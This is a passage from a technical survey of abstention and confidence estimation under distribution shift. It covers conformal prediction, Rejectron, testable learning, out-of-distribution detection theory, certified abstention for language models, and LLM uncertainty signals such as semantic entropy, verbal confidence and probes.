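A more modest aim is to estimate the system's overall accuracy on the new inputs, so that an operator knows when to withdraw it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating this accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

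Their own method uses labelled familiar data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the error rate. If a classifier gets 10% of familiar inputs wrong and has a confidence below 0.7 on 10% of familiar inputs, the threshold is 0.7. If 30% of the new inputs then fall below 0.7, the method predicts an error rate of 30%. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

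The prediction is right only if the share of inputs below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. In the invented system whose confidence barely moved, the error rate without abstention rose from 10% to 40%, but this method would have predicted only a small increase. The method works when confidence falls about as much as accuracy, which an operator can't check without labels.

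### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct answer. Researchers usually call this frequency "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of inputs a system answers, which is also called coverage.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and its developers want a hit rate of 80%. They take nine labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each one, they compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. In order, the scores are

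0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

With n images and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, where the score is 0.70. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at most 0.70, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.30. If the probabilities are 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the set is {cat, dog}. If they are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the set is {cat}.

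This works because, if the new image is like the others, the score for its correct class is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions when sorted with the nine scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct class. A poor classifier's sets contain the correct class as often as a good one's, but they are larger.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten images is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. After a shift that makes the classifier worse, the new score tends to be near the top, and the hit rate falls below 80%.

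A system can use these sets to decide when to abstain, answering only when the set contains one class. But the hit rate doesn't limit selective risk, even without a shift. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain one class, and 10 of those are wrong, while the other 40 contain two classes and always include the right one. The hit rate is 90%, but the selective risk is 10 in 60, or about 17%.

### Conformal prediction after a shift

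Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each labelled example a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. Suppose the images with the three highest scores in the example were taken at night, and that night images have become three times as common relative to daytime ones. The six daytime images then have a weight of 1 each and the three night images a weight of 3 each. A new night image adds a weight of 3, which makes 18 in total. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 80% of 18, or 14.4. The weights add up to 12 at a score of 0.70 and to 15 at 0.90, so the threshold rises to 0.90. The image with probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 now gets the set {cat, dog}.

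This weighting restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the ratio is correct. Developers have to estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The old inputs also have to include every kind of new input, because the ratio is undefined for a kind with no old examples, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. If a kind was very rare in the old data, its weight is very large. In the example, when a new image has a weight above 3.75, the labelled images no longer supply 80% of the total weight, so the new image gets a set with all three classes, which amounts to abstention.

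Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, calculate how much a shift can reduce the hit rate. Their method uses weights w_i that developers fix in advance, for instance to favour recent examples. If the examples are independent,

hit rate ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃_i d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example, which is the largest possible difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

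Suppose developers want a hit rate of 90% and have 99 recent examples at a distance of 0.03 and 900 older ones at a distance of 0.30. The bound guarantees a hit rate of only 35% if every example has a weight of 1, but 84% if the weight of the older examples is reduced to 0. This is a reason to rely on recent data when a distribution changes gradually. But the distance d_i measures differences in the correct answers as well as in the inputs, so nobody can calculate it without labels from the new distribution. The bound is correct in both worlds of the two-worlds example, but the developers don't know which distances to enter.

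The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), needs no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the tolerated miss rate after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set at step t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses. Over T predictions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

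(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

whatever the data do. If α₁ is also 0.10, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 10,000.

The method requires the correct answer after each prediction. This is practical in forecasting, where the outcome is soon known, and Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and election results. It is less practical in cancer screening, because a missed cancer may take years to appear. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the prediction sets may miss the correct answer many times in a row just after a shift and later become very large to compensate.

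### Learning when new inputs can be anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed, and even allow an adversary who knows the classifier to choose them. They do assume that the correct answer for each input never changes, and that the rule determining it belongs to a known class of rules. Their algorithm, Rejectron, also needs a batch of unlabelled new inputs to determine where to abstain.

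Rejectron first trains a classifier h from the class on the labelled data. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the answered inputs on which h disagrees with any classifier in the class that fits the training data make up at most a fraction ε of all the new inputs. The true rule is one of those classifiers, so h's errors on the answered inputs are at most a fraction ε of all the new inputs.

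Suppose, for example, that the inputs are numbers, and a number's true label is positive if it lies in some unknown interval and negative otherwise. The training examples at 1 and 9 are negative, and those from 3 to 7 are positive. All intervals that fit these examples agree except between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9. If many new inputs fall in those gaps, Rejectron abstains there. But it classifies 1,000 as negative, because no interval can contain 7 and 1,000 but not 9. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged 1,000 because it is far from all the training examples. Rejectron can safely answer only because it assumes that the true rule is an interval, and its guarantee doesn't hold if that assumption is wrong.

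With n labelled examples and n unlabelled new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

errors on new inputs ≤ 2ε* and abstentions on old inputs ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. A linear boundary on nine features has a VC dimension of 10. For that class, with δ at 0.05, 100,000 examples of each kind guarantee only that the system gets at most 19.9% of new inputs wrong and abstains on at most 9.9% of old ones. Ten million of each reduce these limits to 2.3% and 1.2%. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root of d/n for every class, whereas without a shift the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n. A modern neural network has a VC dimension at least comparable to its number of weights, so its bound is usually above 100%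 and gives no guarantee.

The theorem limits abstentions on old inputs but not on new ones. No useful limit on new ones is possible in general, because a system that has seen only one kind of input should abstain on almost everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues do prove that the abstention rate on new inputs is at most the rate on old inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the old and new inputs don't overlap, that distance is 1, and the system may abstain on every new input without violating the guarantee. They also show that inputs that have become, for example, at most five times as common add at most five times the old abstention rate.

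The error limit has a similar weakness. It applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, so it doesn't directly limit selective risk. If the system answers only a tenth of those inputs, errors on 2.3% of the total could make 23% of its answers wrong.

Choosing where to abstain after seeing the new inputs protects against an attack that defeats ordinary confidence thresholds, in which an adversary finds one confident error and submits it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters by making 3,000 almost identical copies of one misclassified image for each of eight letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, got these copies wrong because it had fixed its rule beforehand. SelectiveNet did very well when the new inputs were capital letters instead, with an error rate of 0.81%. A simple version of their method trains a classifier to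 tell old inputs from new ones and abstains on those that are clearly new. It made few errors and few unnecessary abstentions in both tests, but the full guarantee requires a more elaborate algorithm.

Noise in the labels weakens the result. If even the best rule in the class gets a share η of both old and new inputs wrong, no algorithm can guarantee that errors on new inputs and abstentions on old ones are both below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this limit is 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using abstention as an excuse for unrepresentative training data. They consider it better to collect more diverse data, even at greater expense, if a system works badly for people with darker skin because few of them were in its training set. Their reason is that abstaining more often for one group can itself cause harm.

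### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule in a class that best fits a set of labels, which can take too long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain faster algorithms by deciding about a whole test set instead of individual inputs. Their learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and either refuses the new data or accepts them and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

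- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness does not cover inputs that have changed, so a learner may refuse a set because of a harmless shift. In the mammography example, it could refuse every batch from a new machine, even if the classifier would have read those images correctly.

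One algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of the input features. It rejects the new data if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from its training value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close on the new one. This helps when the true rule lies between two polynomials that are nearly equal on the training distribution, because the fitted polynomial then stays close to the rule after the shift.

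Checking that two distributions are the same can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Matching moments is much easier, but it is still a lot of work, since 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree four.

A test that needs less computation works for linear boundaries through the origin. The learner estimates the boundary so precisely that only inputs very close to it are in doubt, then checks that few of the new inputs are that close. This applies Rejectron's idea of disagreement between plausible rules to the test set as a whole.

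Klivans and colleagues prove such results for linear boundaries, decision trees and a few other simple classes, mostly when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or consist of random bits. Their method doesn't extend to everything that can be learned without a shift. For convex regions, learning without a shift takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is now the number of features, but any learner that meets both conditions needs time exponential in d.

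Soundness assumes that one rule from the class labels both the old and the new data. Without that assumption, the guaranteed error rate becomes O(λ) + ε, where λ is the lowest sum of error on the training data and error on the new data that any one rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Measuring λ requires labels for the new data. If the correct answers have reversed, as in world B, λ is large, and the learner can accept the test set and return a classifier that is almost always wrong on it.

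### When foreign inputs can be detected

A system that abstains on foreign inputs needs a detector, which usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in principle. If the familiar and foreign distributions overlap, perfect detection is impossible because the same input can come from either. They also proved that detection can be impossible under much stricter assumptions, and conjectured that detection is learnable whenever the class of detectors includes a perfect one and has a finite VC dimension.

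Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this conjecture with a class of detectors that has a VC dimension of only 1. Each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. A perfect detector would reject the number where the foreign inputs lie, but that number can't be determined from familiar examples.

They also distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the detector eventually becomes accurate, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. In the stronger kind, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that satisfies the assumptions.

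| Assumption | Learnable with enough examples | Learnable with a number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and one distribution has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
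| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Even if foreign inputs never overlap with the training distribution, no detector works in every case, because foreign inputs could lie between any two training examples, however close together they are. A detector may still work in a particular case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if half of the inputs are foreign, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% in all such cases.

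The successful detectors accept an input only if there is reason to think it can't be foreign. If foreign inputs are always at least a distance τ from familiar ones, any input closer than τ to a training example is familiar. The detector accepts those inputs and flags the rest, and as examples accumulate, the accepted area covers more of the familiar region. This is close to nearest-neighbour detection, except that the threshold comes from the assumed τ. Familiar data alone can't determine τ, because τ depends on where the foreign inputs are. The number of examples needed can be enormous. A ten-dimensional cube divided into cells a tenth as wide has ten billion cells, and the detector may need an example in most of them.

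### Certified abstention for language models

Two papers from 2026 present methods for certified abstention in language models. Both methods use labelled questions to set a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among the answers below a target.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) measure how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. For each abstention threshold, they compute an upper limit on the error rate, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, and choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the target. They assume that the labelled and later questions are exchangeable, and their proof treats them as independent draws from one distribution.

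They tested seven models on two sets of questions, CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, and randomly split each set into one part for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. Random splits of one dataset are exchangeable, so the experiments contain no shift. On CommonsenseQA, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 21.2% of all questions wrong. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 76.6% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. This confirms that the method can work when its assumption of exchangeability is true.

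The algorithm as printed also differs from the one in the theorem. If there are K thresholds, the theorem gives each one a failure probability of δ/K, because trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. The printed algorithm uses δ for each. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a set order and stopping at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after failures and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. For 500 answers, 1,000 thresholds and a δ of 0.05, the correction increases the margin that the simpler of their two formulas adds to the observed error rate from 5.5 percentage points to 10.

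Even when the guarantee holds, a large share of certified thresholds can be bad, because the theorem only limits how often the method certifies a bad threshold across all attempts. If a model rarely obtains a threshold, luck may explain many of the times it does. With a target error rate of 5%, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model obtained a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA, and its average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

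In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test distribution shifts on language models that choose from a list of options, as in sorting customer messages. Their method predicts errors from several uncertainty signals and certifies a separate threshold for each known kind of data. They claim a guarantee only within a known kind, assuming exchangeability, and state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen.

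They chose thresholds using four familiar tasks and two others that stood in for possible shifts. They then tested two fine-tuned Qwen3 models, each trained three times, on nine shifted datasets, giving 27 tests per model. Three of the datasets contained new kinds of text: banking queries, financial tweets and exam questions. In another, half of the requests fitted none of the specific options. The other five were artificial changes to familiar data, such as reordered options or altered class frequencies. The table gives results for a target error rate of 10%.

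| Rule for answering | 0.6B model: answered | 0.6B model: errors | 0.6B model: tests above 10% | 4B model: answered | 4B model: errors | 4B model: tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal set contains one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
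| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The learned scores kept errors below the target on the smaller model far more often than the highest probability did, although all these scores ranked errors almost equally well. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. The 27 tests reuse the same questions across training runs, so they are not independent.

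With a target error rate of 5%, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, but only because it abstained on almost everything. It answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. It had only 400 familiar examples for certification, too few to confirm such a low error rate unless the answers were almost perfect. On the banking queries and tweets, the smaller model was also wrong in 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions, so no threshold could have made many of its answers safe.

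The certificates failed most clearly when the researchers removed the correct option, which made every answer wrong. With either model, SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of these questions and answered the other roughly 60% incorrectly, despite its 10% target.

SHIFT-JEV can also monitor a stream of inputs and switch to a stricter threshold when it detects a shift. In simulated streams that changed to exam questions, this reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Monitors based on confidence or input similarity almost never detected a change in class frequencies. A test that compared how often the model predicted each class detected 95% to 99% of the complete changes.

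Labels from the new distribution make a new certificate possible. Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on each new task and certified new thresholds on 160 labelled examples per task. The smaller model then answered 44.5% of the requests with many unlisted topics and got 4.5% of those wrong. But it still answered none of the banking queries and only 1.2% of the tweets, and it got 40% of those tweets wrong. Its error rate on the original tasks was 11.6%, above the target, even though those tasks had also received a new certificate.

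## The uncertainty signals inside and around a language model

Every threshold needs a confidence score. An operator can get one from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to its own words, comparing several of its answers to the same question, asking it to state its confidence, or training a small classifier on its internal activations. These scores often disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and that users and downstream software see only the text.

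### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(y|x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The model computes these numbers anyway, so the score costs almost nothing, although outsiders can use it only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

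Long answers get low scores whatever their quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 4 tokens has a probability of 0.66 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. The usual remedy is to take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 for both. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this has worked fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification. Even with this remedy, the score measures how likely the model is to use those exact words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of a single answer, so each can get a low score even if the model never gives any other city.

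Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered. But replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. This is a bad sign for semantic shift, where the model needs that option because none of the listed answers is right.

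Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say this happens even when accuracy improves, partly because common benchmarks give a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know". Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature restored most of the lost calibration on several tests. Developers of newer models rarely publish the figures that would show whether this still works. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

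### Agreement between samples

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much these answers differ in meaning. One samples about ten answers and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The score is the entropy of the groups:

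SE = −Σ_c P(c|x) ln P(c|x)

where P(c|x) is the share of the sampled probability that belongs to meaning c. If the token probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of the answers instead, which worked about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

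If all ten answers meant Canberra, the entropy would be 0 regardless of phrasing. A method that counted each phrasing as a separate answer would give ten different phrasings of that answer an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions and used each score to predict which answers were wrong. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled training questions. However, it requires generating extra answers and sometimes groups them incorrectly. When asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put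 these answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

No measure of agreement can detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.98. In about 82% of cases, all ten samples will be "Sydney" and the entropy will be 0, just as it would be for a question that the model answers correctly with the same probability. More samples would give a better estimate of the model's distribution of answers, but that distribution doesn't show whether the most likely answer is true. The samples all come from the same weights, so a misconception in the training data affects all of them, much as averaging an ensemble doesn't remove a mistake that all its members share.

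Some shifts produce mainly this kind of error. If a country has changed its prime minister since the model's training data were collected, the model may name the old one every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They infer that confabulations are a large share of all errors, since semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect other kinds. But they tested models from 2023, and the share may be different in newer ones.

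### Stated confidence

Asking for a confidence percentage works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the answer. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, so it need not reflect the probabilities behind the answer.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) compared several uncertainty signals in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% of the questions right but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing. The entropy of the answer's first token reached 0.701, and the best classifier on the model's activations reached 0.837.

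Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better confidence estimates. For each of 2,000 training questions, the target confidence depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt, which was preregistered, used only questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. In a second attempt, which was not preregistered, Cacioli included the questions that the model got wrong, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell to 49.7%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

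Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but this measure counts how many of the ten samples are correct, which requires the answer key. An operator who can see only whether the samples agree can't compute it.

Kadavath and colleagues combined a question about confidence with token probabilities. They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability of the letter A, which they call P(True). Without examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, but calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 worked examples. On questions with short answers, showing the model several of its other samples for comparison also helped. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, the method had an average AUROC of 0.698. The examples came from the task itself, and an operator may not have any after a shift.

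### Probes, and the first test of whether they transfer

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activations h by a list of weights v and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · h))

A developer fits v on questions where the model's answers are known to be right or wrong. Once fitted, the probe needs only one run of the model and can give a score before the model writes anything. It requires access to the model's activations, and its scores depend on the questions used to fit it.

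Kadavath and colleagues were among the first to measure this dependence. They added an output to the model that predicts P(IK), the probability of "I know", from the question alone, and trained it together with the rest of the model. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They trained one version on trivia questions only and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

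| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

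The confidence estimates learned from trivia transferred only partly to other tasks. On arithmetic, the ranking was excellent but the probabilities were much too low, so a threshold set on trivia would have rejected many correct answers. On story completion, the model gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K but changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident there. A developer therefore couldn't have known in advance whether to raise or lower the scores.

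It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects a model's knowledge of itself, since a predictor could do well just by learning which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues found only a little model-specific knowledge when they compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On questions that only one of the two models got right, each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the ones it got right than on the ones the other got right.

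The predictor did respond sensibly to one kind of change it wasn't trained for, the addition of source material or hints to the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, this rose to 78%. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones did, though incorrect hints still raised it somewhat.

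### What a trained predictor learns

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for this partial transfer. They trained ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy and examined what the predictions tracked. (The paper puts the upper limit at 9 billion, but its list includes Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion.) The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (mainly scientific subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a generator of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets. The researchers split each dataset by topic, so that no test topic appeared in training.

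They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not they favour the correct option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here M is the number of options and p_i is the probability of option i. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

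Before training, the models stated their confidence as a percentage, which had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Yax and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the final activations, together with a small set of extra weights inside the model. On the test topics, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the way of measuring confidence also changed from a stated percentage to a probe.

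The average combines two opposite patterns. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on new medical topics, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were close to the model's actual accuracy where it was reliably right, but far too high on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy often did. With arithmetic questions the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency.

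Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of one-digit numbers. In the other datasets, a test topic could be philosophy or ophthalmology, with nothing similar in training.

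To check this, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table shows the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative number means the predictions correlated more with consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

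The predictions followed accuracy only when the model had been trained on similar questions. When models were trained on the other subjects, their predictions followed consistency on arithmetic questions too, so arithmetic questions are not inherently easier to judge.

The same pattern appeared among individual questions. For each of 38,581 test questions, the researchers used a separate model to measure the average distance to the 100 most similar questions in each training set. The further a question was from the training questions, the more the probe's prediction resembled consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). During training, the predictions also followed consistency first and accuracy later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy, so the probe was not just copying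 the output probabilities.

Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to the model. The model has its own distribution of answers for every question, including unfamiliar ones. But it can learn whether those answers are true only from examples marked right or wrong, just as an outside observer might learn that the model is good at addition and bad at pharmacology. Such a record is little help in predicting how accurate the model will be on new subjects. The small difference between Kadavath and colleagues' two models fits this account, since two similar models would have similar records.

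A trained predictor used for abstention can therefore lose its main advantage over sampling just when the inputs change. The probe may still be useful, because its correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new medical topics is high and it needs only one run of the model instead of ten. But on distant questions it is likely to miss the errors that the model repeats, which semantic entropy also misses.

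The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. The models were small, stored at reduced precision, and answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The measure of distance came from a single model. In the comparison between datasets, only arithmetic pairs counted as close, so closeness is hard to separate from subject. The trained copy of each model can no longer answer questions, so a system would need to run the original as well.

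### Better transfer in models that reason

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more to base their confidence on. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two such models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence twice. The model gives one number after reading the problem and another after its reasoning and answer. During training it attempts each problem several times. The target for the first number is the share of attempts that succeed, because at that point the model can't know how this attempt will go. The target for the second is 1 if this attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each number p with target t, the model receives a reward of

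1 − (p − t)²

in addition to a reward for correct answers.

The training problems were all mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues tested the second number on new mathematics problems, GPQA (hard science questions), and TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). In the table, "before" refers to a model trained only to write its answers in the required format.

| Test questions | Model | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
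|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
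| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, even though the training used only mathematics. But on GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three-quarters while its AUROC stayed the same. It had become less confident about these questions overall, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have got by stating 38% confidence every time. The larger model did learn to rank its answers better, especially on TriviaQA.

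The two-number design helps calibration more than ranking. Swapping the two targets raised the calibration error on all three unfamiliar datasets. For the larger model on GPQA, the error rose from 0.025 to 0.143, while AUROC barely changed. A simpler method trains the model to state one number after its answer that matches its success rate over several attempts. This method had a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA with both models, so an operator who can choose a threshold from labelled examples might prefer it.

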